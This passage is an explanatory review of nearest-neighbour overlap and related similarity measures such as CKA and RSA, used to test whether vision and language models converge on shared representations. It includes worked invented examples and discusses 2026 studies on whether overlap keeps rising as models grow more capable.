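# Nearest-neighbour overlap as evidence that different AI models converge on shared representations

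## What it would mean for different models to share a representation

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures how similarly two artificial neural networks arrange the same set of items. For each item, a researcher finds the handful of other items that the first network places closest to it, does the same for the second network, and counts the neighbours that appear on both lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this score as its main evidence that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on one statistical model of the world. The claim prompted much further work, and in 2026 several groups re-examined the score. Much of their dispute is about what it can detect.

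### Embeddings and the distances between them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and this new list is the layer's *embedding* of the input. An embedding often has hundreds or thousands of numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each input is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A trained network (a *model*) with thirty layers produces thirty embeddings of the same photograph, so anyone comparing two models has to decide which layers to compare.

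Training adjusts the whole network until its output serves the task, and nobody chooses what the coordinates mean. The information is in where the points lie relative to one another. In a competent vision model, two photographs of dogs land close together and a photograph of a truck lands farther away. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. For embeddings of length one, this equals the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Huh and colleagues characterise a model's *representation* by the full table of these similarities, which they call its kernel. Below, "representation" means this whole arrangement of points, not the embedding of any single item.

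A small invented example shows why the table is a better object of comparison than the coordinates. Two models with only two dimensions each embed three pictures:

| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| truck | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The similarities are the same in both models: 0.8 between dog and wolf, 0 between wolf and truck, and −0.6 between dog and truck. Comparing the models number by number hides this, because model B is model A rotated by ninety degrees, which puts B's wolf exactly where A's truck is. Rotation changes the coordinates but preserves every angle and distance. In real models, the lists may also differ in length, so their numbers can't be paired up at all. A table of similarities has one row and one column per item whatever the number of dimensions, so two tables for the same items can always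 be compared entry by entry.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) measures the similarity between every pair of examples inside each model separately, then compares the two patterns. It argues that a good measure should ignore rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not every reversible linear change, such as a stretch along only some directions, even though the next layer of a network could undo it. The paper proves that a measure that ignores all reversible linear changes gives the same result for any model with at least as many dimensions as there are items in the test. Large language models, with several thousand coordinates per embedding, easily meet that condition on a test of a thousand items.

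### From stitching to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Before anyone compared pictures with text in this way, researchers tested whether two vision models had learned interchangeable parts. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the first few layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, with those of another network. Without any adjustment, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images, as one would expect if coordinates mean different things in the two networks. They then added a simple trainable layer to translate between the two, a technique now known as *model stitching*, and found that early layers were close to interchangeable and later ones much less so. AlexNet on its own misclassified 43% of the test images. With four convolutional layers from a network trained on the same photographs, the hybrid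 misclassified 46%. When the layers came from a network trained on a different collection, of scenes and places, replacing the first layer did not increase the error, but replacing five raised it to 65%.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, each successful network has its own internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same ones. The paper's experiments favoured the "Anna Karenina" scenario. Stitching together two networks of the same architecture, one trained with human labels and the other without, reduced accuracy by at most about five percentage points.

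But stitching can succeed even where a true match seems unlikely. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, obtained high accuracy in small networks even when they joined layers from very different depths. They suspected that the trainable layer was finding some other input that happened to give similar results. A successful stitch would then show that one model's embeddings contain what the other needs, but not whether the two models arrange their embeddings in the same way. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids the trainable layer by describing each item through its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, sum up the finding behind that method, which is that the coordinates change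 between training runs while the relative angles persist.

Huh and colleagues extended the Anna Karenina scenario to a wider range of models and proposed what those models converge to. Their Platonic representation hypothesis says that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different *modalities* (kinds of input, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces." By a statistical model of reality they mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate our data, or more loosely, of which events occur and which tend to occur together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects, as models see only data such as photographs and sentences. On this view, bigger models trained on more tasks should have fewer workable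 ways to represent the world, and so should drift towards the same one. Huh and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold for systems that must do well at many tasks, and they allow that a narrow system, such as one that only predicts protein structures, may rely on shortcuts of its own.

### How a picture can be compared with a sentence

A vision model cannot take in a sentence, and a text-only language model cannot take in a photograph, so the two never embed the same input. Paired data get round this. Suppose a collection holds a thousand photographs, each with its caption. The vision model embeds the photographs and the language model embeds the captions, and each yields a table of similarities with a thousand rows and columns. If pair 17 is a lighthouse and pair 402 a harbour, the entry in row 17, column 402 of the first table records how similar the two photographs are, and the same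 entry of the second table records how similar the two captions are. In symbols, with *x* for images, *y* for captions and *f* for the embedding function of each model:

K_img(i, j) = ⟨f_img(x_i), f_img(x_j)⟩

K_text(i, j) = ⟨f_text(y_i), f_text(y_j)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. Only the pair numbers connect the tables. The method doesn't measure the distance from a photograph to its own caption, which would be meaningless because the two are in different spaces. It also treats a photograph and its caption as two views of one thing. This is a convenient but fairly strong assumption, since most captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

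The same few models and data recur throughout the debate. WIT is a collection of Wikipedia images with their captions. Huh and colleagues drew 1,024 pairs from it, and later studies keep using that set. DINOv2 is a vision model trained on images without labels or captions. CLIP is a vision model trained together with a text encoder so that each picture's representation is close to its caption's, so any agreement between CLIP and a language model is partly by design. LLaMA is a family of language models trained to predict the next piece of a text.

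### Different measures of agreement

Kornblith and colleagues introduced *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, to express the similarity of the two tables as a single number from 0 to 1. CKA subtracts each table's averages, treats each table as one long list, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Every pair of items affects the result, but the few directions along which the points spread out most have by far the largest influence.

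*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and even species. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of RSA to AI models. It ranks all the pairwise distances in each of two models from smallest to largest, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. The result therefore depends on the entire ordering, including fine distinctions.

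Nearest-neighbour overlap measures only which items count as near, not how near they are or how everything else is arranged. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They then turned to nearest neighbours, suggesting that CKA was too strict for the purpose because it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That preference is sensible, but they adopted it after the stricter measure had shown little, and it narrows what a positive result can mean.

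The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether two models share a representation. Bansal and colleagues stitched together vision networks trained with and without labels with little loss of accuracy, yet the networks' CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the case. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain such conflicts by ranking tests of agreement by strength. Two models that agree on every distance between items must also agree on every item's neighbours. But models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, because changing the distances while keeping their order leaves every item's neighbours the same. In their account, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in its idealised form, claims agreement on all distances, while the evidence for it comes from a test near the bottom of the ranking. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting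 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had already proposed a narrower claim to match the evidence, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that vision and language models "share a representation" may mean that two models agree more than they would by chance, that they agree strongly, that agreement grows as models become more capable, or that the representation they are approaching is a model of reality. Writers on the subject easily move from one claim to another, but each needs its own evidence. The comparison with chance has to come first, because a score that unrelated models could reach supports none of the other three claims.

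Unrelated models do not score zero on similarity measures, because some similarity arises by chance. Gröger and colleagues call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". The standard way to get a baseline is to shuffle the captions, so that photographs are paired with other pictures' text, and compute the score again. The new score does not depend on the content of the original pairs, but its size depends on the measure. For CKA, it rises with the number of dimensions, so two models can look similar merely because their representations have many dimensions.

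A score can be far above chance and still show weak agreement. When chance is tiny, a score of 0.01 can be hundreds of times higher than chance, even though the models share only one neighbour in every hundred. To judge whether a score is high, we need a reference value, such as the score that two good vision models reach on the same photographs. We also need to know whether the models agree on fine distinctions, such as between one dog and another, as well as coarse ones, like dogs and trucks. Koepke and colleagues stress that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. In the original study, the best score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with much left to explain.

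Convergence, strictly speaking, means that models' representations become more alike as the models improve. Evidence for it has to come from many models of differing ability, preferably ones released after the trend was first measured. How much overlap grows is separate from how high it is. Overlap could double from 0.05 to 0.10 as models improve and then stop rising, and two models could agree closely without their successors agreeing any better.

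The claim that models converge on a representation of reality needs further evidence, because nearest-neighbour overlap compares models only with each other. Two models could score highly because both represent the world accurately, or because their training data overlap. Koepke and colleagues suggest that broad agreement on categories is what one would expect from overlapping internet data. Higher overlap, however well measured, cannot decide between these explanations. That requires either an argument for why learning should lead to a model of the world, which Huh and colleagues offer for an idealised case, or a comparison with something outside the models.

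## How neighbour overlap is computed and what it leaves out

Counting shared neighbours is simple. Most of the decisions in Huh and colleagues' procedure come before the count, in choosing which numbers represent a photograph or a caption. One comes after it, in choosing which of several hundred scores to report.

### From a photograph and a caption to one score

The vision models in the study are transformers, which cut a picture into small patches and process them together with an extra element called the *class token*. Huh and colleagues take the class token's embedding at every layer as a summary of the whole picture.

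A language model has no such summary. It splits a caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate embedding for each token at each layer. Huh and colleagues average these embeddings to get one for the whole caption. They also tried using only the last token, because the model processes text from left to right and only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole caption, but this "did not show any strong alignment signal". Placing the caption in a prompt that asks what the image shows, and then taking the last token, gave similar trends to averaging and slightly lower scores. The published overlaps therefore describe averaged embeddings, and the same models would have looked much less alike on the same captions if the plain last token had been used.

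The next two steps clean the numbers. Transformers tend to produce a few coordinates with extremely large values. If one coordinate is near 50 for every caption and the others are below 1, all captions seem to point in nearly the same direction, and the informative differences hardly affect the result. Huh and colleagues therefore clamp the values: they find the 95th percentile and cut anything larger down to it. They also normalise each embedding, dividing it by its length so that the new length is 1. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity and ordinary straight-line distance give the same neighbours, because

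distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

and the distance shrinks whenever the cosine grows.

It is unclear whether embeddings are normalised or clamped first. The appendix to the original paper mentions normalising and then clamping, but doesn't state that they are applied in that order. Koepke and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, normalise and then clamp in their main text. In their appendix, they clamp each dimension and then normalise, and attribute this to Huh and colleagues. The order affects the result. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but clamping it at 0.7 gives (0.6, 0.7), whose length is about 0.92. Unless the embeddings are normalised again, their inner product is no longer a cosine, and those that lost a lot of length seem less similar to everything. Clamping first avoids this and is the more sensible reading, but anyone comparing scores from two papers should check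 that both used the same order.

With clean embeddings in hand, the researcher finds the *k* nearest other items for each item, separately in each model. Huh and colleagues use *k* = 10. For models A and B and an evaluation set (the items among which neighbours are sought) of *n* items, the score is

overlap(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of the *k* items nearest to item *i* in model A, leaving out *i* itself, and N_B(i) is the same for model B. The vertical bars count the items that both sets contain. Dividing by *k* turns the count into a share, and the sum and the factor 1/n average that share over all items. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, a model fills 10,240 places in its lists. The original study's best score between pictures and text, 0.16, means that about 1,640 of those entries are the same in the other model's lists.

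The overlap score compares one layer of one model with one layer of the other. Nobody knows in advance at what depth a vision model and a language model might agree, so Huh and colleagues compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest, the layer maximum. They borrowed this idea from BrainScore, which rates vision networks by how closely they resemble the brain. One of their comparisons also uses embeddings joined end to end. Two models with 24 and 32 layers yield 768 single-layer scores. The maximum of so many scores tends to be high even for unrelated models, so it needs its own correction.

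### Six items on a line

An invented example with *k* = 2 shows the counting. Six items lie on a line, so that each embedding is a single number and the distance between two items is the difference between their numbers. There is nothing to clamp or normalise. In model A the positions are

a = 0, b = 1, c = 2.5, d = 6, e = 7.2, f = 9.

In model A, c is grouped with a and b. Model B is the same except that c is at 5, across the gap and next to d.

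| Item | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | b, c | 2 |
| b | a, c | a, c | 2 |
| c | b, a | d, e | 0 |
| d | e, f | c, e | 1 |
| e | d, f | d, f | 2 |
| f | e, d | e, d | 2 |

The models share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.75.

Items a and b both keep c as a neighbour in model B, even though c has moved well away from both. The distance from a to c has doubled from 2.5 to 5, but c is still the second-nearest item to a because the next candidate, d, is 6 away. Item d loses f from its list in model B, even though the distance between them is 3 in both models, because c is now closer to d than f is. Whether two items count as neighbours therefore depends on the other items in the evaluation set as well as on the distance between them.

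The word "mutual" in the measure's name refers to agreement between two models, not to two items each being among the other's nearest. In the example, c is one of a's two nearest items in model B, so the score counts c as a's neighbour there even though a is not one of c's two nearest. An older technique with nearly the same name does require both items to be neighbours of each other. As Lu and colleagues define it, an item from one set and an item from another form a mutual nearest-neighbour pair if each is among the other's nearest in the opposite set. This requires distances between the two sets, and no such distance is defined between a photograph and a caption in separate spaces.

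### The same neighbours at very different distances

As Gröger and colleagues note, neighbour overlap depends only on the rank order of distances, so squaring all the distances from one item, or taking their logarithms, does not change the score. In the original experiment, each item has 1,023 others to rank, but the score uses only which ten are nearest, not their order or the order of the remaining 1,013.

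A third model makes the loss plain. Model C places the six items at

a = 0, b = 3, c = 1, d = 100, e = 104, f = 101.

All six items have the same two nearest neighbours in C as in A. For example, the two nearest to a are still b and c, and the two nearest to d are still e and f. With *k* = 2, the overlap between A and C is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the gap between c and d has grown from 3.5 to 99. The order within each group has also changed, and no item has the same single nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap with *k* = 1 is 0.

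This happens because the items form groups of exactly *k* + 1 members. If two models produce the same groups, and the groups are far enough apart, each item's *k* nearest neighbours are the other members of its group. The overlap is then perfect, even if the models differ completely in how they arrange items within a group and in which groups they place close together. Real evaluation sets are less regular, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever a set contains about ten close relatives of each item.

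The cut-off at *k* also makes the score change in jumps. Between models A and B, the distance from c to e falls from 4.7 to 2.2, but e's list stays the same because d and f are still nearer. If c moved from 5 to 5.5 in model B, it would be 1.7 from e and would replace f, which is 1.8 away. The overlap with model A would then drop from 0.75 to 0.67. A shift of half a unit near the edge of a list can therefore affect the score more than a much larger shift elsewhere. These effects partly average out over a thousand items, but the score for a single item is only a rough measure.

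The average also doesn't show how overlap is distributed across items. An overlap of 0.16 could mean that nearly every item shares one or two of its ten neighbours, or that 16% of the items share all ten and the rest share none. The second case could arise if the collection includes some sets of near-identical pictures with near-identical captions. Distinguishing the two cases requires the scores of the individual items.

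Gröger and colleagues tested how much the missing distances matter for real models. They used a version of CKA set to give weight only to close pairs while still accounting for how close they are. After they corrected for chance, this version showed no alignment between vision and language models, but neighbour overlap remained. The contrast between models A and C is exaggerated, but something similar happens in practice.

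### Why Huh and colleagues did not use CKA

Huh and colleagues set CKA aside as too strict after it had shown only a very weak trend. Their appendix supports this judgement with a derivation that turns CKA into neighbour overlap in two steps. Before scaling, CKA is a sum over all pairs of items,

Σ_i Σ_j K_A(i, j) × K_B(i, j)

where K_A(i, j) is the similarity of items *i* and *j* in model A, less the average similarity between *i* and all the items. Dividing by the same sum for each model paired with itself (strictly, by the square root of the product of the two) brings the result to between 0 and 1. A set of 1,024 items has 523,776 distinct pairs, and most of them join things that have nothing to do with each other.

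The first step is to multiply each term by α(i, j), which is 1 if *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* in both models, and 0 otherwise. This removes the unrelated pairs. Huh and colleagues call the result, after scaling, *centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment*, or CKNNA. The second step replaces the product of similarities with 1, as if all near neighbours were equally near. What remains is a count:

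Σ_i Σ_j α(i, j) = n × k × overlap

In the six-item example, this is 9 = 6 × 2 × 0.75. Neighbour overlap is a reduced version of CKA's sum that drops the distant pairs and ignores how similar the remaining pairs are.

CKNNA also let them test whether the distant pairs caused the weak trend. With *k* at 1,024, it matches CKA except in how it treats each item's similarity to itself. As they lowered *k*, alignment rose more consistently with the language models' ability. Their graph divides each curve by its own standard deviation, so it shows how steady the rise is but not how large. They chose a local measure after seeing the first results, but the gradual improvement in consistency as *k* falls supports that choice better than a single favourable result would have.

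Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a different result with CKA. Their uncorrected CKA scores rose with the ability of the language models, and the trend disappeared only after they corrected for chance. This suggests another reason to prefer neighbour overlap, whose chance level depends much less on the number of dimensions.

The choice of measure seems to matter less when comparing models of the same modality. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using neighbour overlap and other measures, and most of the measures ranked the pairs of models in much the same order. Results between vision and language models varied more, both with the measure and with the task the vision model had learned.

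### Variants of the score

Several variants restore some of the information that neighbour overlap discards. CKNNA restores the degrees of similarity among shared neighbours, but papers may compute it differently. The formula in Huh and colleagues' appendix subtracts the averages and then removes the pairs that are not neighbours. According to *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), their released code removes the pairs first. The averages then include a zero for every removed pair, so a program written from the printed formula may not reproduce the released code's scores.

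Two other variants depend on the order of the neighbours. One finds the longest run of neighbours that appears in the same order in both lists, allowing gaps, and divides its length by *k*. The other counts the edits needed to turn one list into the other. Huh and colleagues describe both as slow to compute, which may explain why later work rarely uses them.

*Cycle-kNN* takes an item, finds its nearest neighbours in one model, and checks whether any of them has the original item among its own nearest neighbours in the other model. The score is the share of items that pass this test. Gröger and colleagues describe it as stricter than neighbour overlap, but its score isn't always lower, because an item passes if just one neighbour meets the condition, and with *k* = 10 there are ten neighbours that could. The score can also depend on which model is used for the first step.

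The three invented models show how much these choices can change a score. The table gives the similarity of models B and C to model A, with *k* = 2 unless stated otherwise. It also includes CKA and RSA for comparison. RSA correlates the two models' rankings of all pairwise distances.

| Measure | A and B (c changes group) | A and C (groups reordered and pushed apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.75 | 1.00 |
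| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Longest common order | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cycle-kNN | 0.83 or 1.00, depending on direction | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| RSA | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Model C is more similar to model A when measured by neighbour overlap with two neighbours, but model B is more similar when measured by CKA, RSA, the order-sensitive score or overlap with a single neighbour. Model B moves one item and leaves all the other distances unchanged, while model C keeps the groups and changes nearly everything else. All of these results are valid, because which model counts as more similar depends on what we want to know.

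The original appendix is also inconsistent about how the overlap is scaled. A table describes it as "intersection over union", the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of different items in the two lists together, but the formula divides the number of shared neighbours by *k*. For two lists of ten with two items in common, dividing by *k* gives 0.2, and intersection over union gives 2/18, or 0.11. At low levels of agreement, dividing by *k* therefore gives nearly twice the score.

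Intersection over union is useful when the neighbour lists differ in length, as they do in a variant by Koepke and colleagues that fixes a similarity threshold instead of a number of neighbours. For each item in a starting set, they record how similar its *k*-th nearest neighbour is in each model, and they keep that similarity as the item's threshold for that model. When they add more items to the evaluation set, every item at least that similar counts as a neighbour, however many there are.

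Adding a seventh item, g, at 0.5 in both A and B shows the difference. With *k* fixed at 2, the nearest items to a are now g and b, and c drops out in both models although neither a nor c has moved. With a fixed radius, c stays on a's list and g joins it. As the evaluation set gets denser, a fixed *k* therefore limits the lists to closer and closer neighbours, while with a fixed radius the cutoff distance stays the same and the lists grow.

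## Whether overlap rises as models become more capable

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with each other and with language models to show that agreement grows with capability. Both comparisons used models released by mid-2024, so later models provide a new test of the claim.

### The original trend

Huh and colleagues measured the ability of the 78 vision models using VTAB, a collection of 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they trained a simple linear classifier on each model's embeddings, without changing the model itself, and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average overlap within each group, using 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. Overlap was high among models that solved many tasks, and lower both among weak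 models and between weak and strong ones.

The mix of models makes this result harder to interpret. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks of one design (ResNet-18) trained on different sets of images, many of them synthetic. Another 11 were somewhat larger networks (ResNet-50), nine of them also trained on synthetic images. One model was untrained, with random weights, and the other 17 were vision transformers, from tiny to giant. The weak groups therefore probably contained many models trained on unusual images, while the strong groups contained models trained on ordinary photographs. Grouping by ability doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of similar training data.

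The comparison between pictures and text used language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from WIT. Huh and colleagues measured a language model's ability by how well it predicts text, using *bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed for each byte of text when the model's predictions are used to compress it. Better models need fewer bits, so the plotted score was 1 minus this number, measured on 4 million tokens of web text. Overlap with vision models rose roughly linearly with this score and reached about 0.16. Huh and colleagues also report that better vision models overlapped more with language models.

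Besides DINOv2 and CLIP, the vision models included some trained to classify images and others trained to fill in hidden patches. The CLIP models had the highest overlap, as one would expect from their training with captions, but their overlap fell after they were fine-tuned to classify images. Fine-tuning barely changed their size, so the training task can affect overlap independently of size.

Huh and colleagues also compared language models' overlap with DINOv2 to their scores on two benchmarks, adding newer families such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Accuracy rose linearly with overlap on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers describe the pattern as resembling "emergence", in which accuracy stays low over much of the range and then climbs quickly.

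### A test on 55 language models

Koepke and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 1,024 pairs with 55 language models. Nineteen came from the original study, and the other 36 were newer, including Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B. They measured each model's ability on six benchmarks. HellaSwag and Wikitext (predicting Wikipedia text) are close to what language models learn in their main training. The other four test school science (ARC Challenge), mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and logical reasoning (LogiQA2).

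For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, predicting a model's overlap from its benchmark score. They then used that line to predict the overlap of the newer models and measured its success as

R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − average)²

where the sums run over the newer models and the average is their own average overlap. An R² of 1 means that the old line predicts every new model exactly. At 0, it does no better than guessing the average for all of them, and below 0 it does worse. The table gives the results, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2.

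| Benchmark | 19 older models (line fitted to these) | 36 newer models | Newer base models only | Newer post-trained models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

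The lines fitted to the older models partly hold for the newer ones on the two benchmarks closest to language modelling, but fail on the other four. The failure on ARC is the most telling, because its line described the older models nearly as well as the HellaSwag line did, yet it predicts the newer models less accurately than simply using their average. The failure on GSM8K is less surprising, because its line accounted for only a third of the variation among the older models.

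The last two columns address the possibility that *post-training* hides a trend that still holds for *base models*. Base models have only learned to predict text. Many newer models have also gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions or to imitate worked reasoning, and this could pull their embeddings away from those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested 25 newer base models and 20 post-trained ones separately, and the old line did not fit either group on any benchmark.

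The split also weakens the partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext, where R² is positive for the newer models together but negative within each group. This may be partly because the sets of models differ slightly. But the pooled R² can also be positive because the two groups differ from each other, even if the line predicts poorly within each. A narrower group also has less variation, which makes a negative R² more likely, so the very low values in the last column aren't a reliable measure of how badly the trend failed.

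Koepke and colleagues give more weight to the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks because recent models' scores are bunched near the top of the other two. That is a fair reason, but Huh and colleagues based their main result on how well models predict text. Training on mathematics problems may also improve a model's school mathematics with little effect on which captions it represents as similar. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of benchmark.

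Koepke and colleagues also conclude that overlap has levelled off, since newer models that outperform Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the older set, do not overlap more with DINOv2. This held for all four sizes of DINOv2. When they repeated the test with chance-corrected RSA and CKA, the line fitted to the older models had a negative R² for the newer ones on all six benchmarks. Smoothed curves, which don't assume a straight line, flattened over the range of the newer models. For RSA this breaks a clear earlier trend, at least on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but for CKA the earlier trend was weak, since the line explained at most about 30% of the variation among the older models.

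This conclusion is limited because the test varies only the language model, while under the hypothesis agreement should grow as both language and vision models improve. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed vision model can itself limit the score. The test also leaves out the largest commercial models, because the method needs embeddings from every layer, which requires public weights. The language models it includes have at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training). It uses only 1,024 pairs, and with a million pairs and ten neighbours the original trend disappears even among the models that first showed it.

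### A reply with different captions

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the Wikipedia captions made the trend hard to detect. Many of these captions are short and describe little of the picture. A stronger language model can't represent visual details that are missing from its input, so its advantage might not appear in the score.

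They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on three collections: WIT, the original set; CC3M, which has short captions written by a model; and DOCCI, which has long, detailed descriptions written by people. For each collection, they measured overlap on 1,024 image-text pairs using ten neighbours, then computed the correlation across language models between accuracy on MMLU and overlap with DINOv3. A correlation of 1 would mean that overlap rises with accuracy in a straight line, and 0 that there is no linear relation. They averaged over five random samples for CC3M and DOCCI, but used only one for WIT because the original subset contains exactly 1,024 pairs.

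The correlation between accuracy and overlap was 0.46 on WIT, 0.26 on CC3M and 0.66 on DOCCI. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from 0 would arise by chance about one time in four on CC3M and about one time in a thousand on DOCCI. The DOCCI correlation was still 0.66 after correction for chance-level overlap, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' summary that neighbour overlap still grows with model size after calibration.

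DOCCI's captions are much longer than the others, so length alone might have explained its result. To test this, Herbst and colleagues asked a language model to summarise each DOCCI caption to about a tenth of its length. The summaries were not always that short. In the example they print, a caption of roughly 175 words still has about 35 in its shortest version. Even so, the captions lost most of their detail, and the correlation fell only to 0.59.

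Herbst and colleagues conclude that clean, visually informative captions reveal the trend. Their results fit this account, but DOCCI differs from WIT in its photographs as well as its captions, and either difference could explain the results. Recomputing the correlation with new captions for the WIT photographs would separate the two explanations.

The number of models is also small. With 21 models, the approximate 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.66, and just above 0 to about 0.75 for a correlation of 0.46. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because models from the same family aren't independent of one another. The evidence for a positive relation on DOCCI is fairly secure, but it's uncertain how much stronger that relation is than the one on WIT.

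The relationship also depends on the benchmark used to measure capability. On DOCCI, overlap had a correlation of 0.73 with ARC accuracy but no significant correlation with GSM8K accuracy. Herbst and colleagues suggest that ARC and MMLU require factual knowledge that pictures also reflect, while mathematical reasoning has less to do with what is visible. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, overlap rises with some abilities and not others, which is a narrower claim than that overlap rises with capability in general.

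### How an old line can fail while the correlation stays positive

Koepke and colleagues asked whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones. Herbst and colleagues asked whether overlap and accuracy rise together across a set of models. An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that older models follow the line

overlap = 0.03 + 0.2 × accuracy

and three new models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The old line predicts overlaps of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19. The table shows three possible outcomes.

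| What the new models do | Actual overlaps | Correlation with accuracy | R² of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rises half as fast | 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 | 1.00 | −6.0 |
| Overlap rises as fast, from a lower level | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 1.00 | −2.4 |
| Overlap has no linear relation to accuracy | 0.15, 0.13, 0.15 | 0.00 | −11.0 |

R² is negative in every case, even though overlap rises steadily with accuracy in the first two. A negative value shows only that the old line no longer fits. Koepke and colleagues rely on their plots and smoothed curves as evidence that overlap has stopped rising.

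Overlap can correlate strongly with capability across a set of models even if it has stopped rising among the best ones. Suppose six models have accuracies of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and overlaps of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The correlation is 0.93, even though the best three models have the same overlap. The 21 models that Herbst and colleagues compared include older and weaker families such as BLOOMZ, so a rise among the weaker models and a plateau among the stronger ones could produce the correlations they found.

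The two sets of results don't contradict each other, and Herbst and colleagues describe their weaker correlation on WIT as consistent with the earlier findings. Overlap clearly rises from weak language models to moderately capable ones. It is still undecided whether it keeps rising among the strongest models, and the answer may differ between WIT and DOCCI. A fairly simple test that has not been done would include only recent models, use captions like DOCCI's, and report the slope as well as the correlation.

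If there is a plateau, scaling may not be able to remove its cause. Huh and colleagues allow that when a caption carries less information than its picture, agreement can rise only up to some limit. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, trace this to the data, and expect it to persist at any scale. A linear map is a different test from neighbour overlap, and overlap could still rise for some time despite a permanent mismatch. But such a mismatch would rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which larger models eventually come to share one representation.

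### Video, sound, world models and brains

The evidence for a trend is weaker outside images and text. Koepke and colleagues compared language models with a video model and with an audio model, using about a thousand items for each. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video model, but agreement with the audio model barely changed. They suggest that the audio captions may be too terse for a better language model to show any advantage. Both experiments covered fewer models than the one on images.

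In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence during the training of *world models*, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. They trained several world models with the same predictor design in five simulated environments, including mazes and a rope-moving task. Each predictor received its view of the environment through a different fixed vision model. The reference was a predictor that used the smallest DINOv2, after ten passes through the training data.

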